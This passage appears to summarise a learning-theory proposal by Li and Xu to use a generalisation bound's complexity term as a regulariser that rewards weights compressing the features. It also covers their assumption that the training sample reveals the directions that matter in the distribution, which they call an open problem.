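Li and Xu propose adding the right side of the formula to the training loss as a penalty, or regulariser. The learner would then lower its own complexity term by finding weights that compress the features.

To do this with a guarantee, the learner must be able to compute the term. The version that Li and Xu prove without extra conditions also depends on how the features vary over the whole distribution, which is unknown. To make the term depend on the features on the training sample instead, they assume that the sample reveals, to a fixed precision, the directions that matter in the distribution. They call it a substantive open problem to verify this condition from regularity properties of the features. One alternative they suggest is to split the sample, which would leave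 fewer examples for training.
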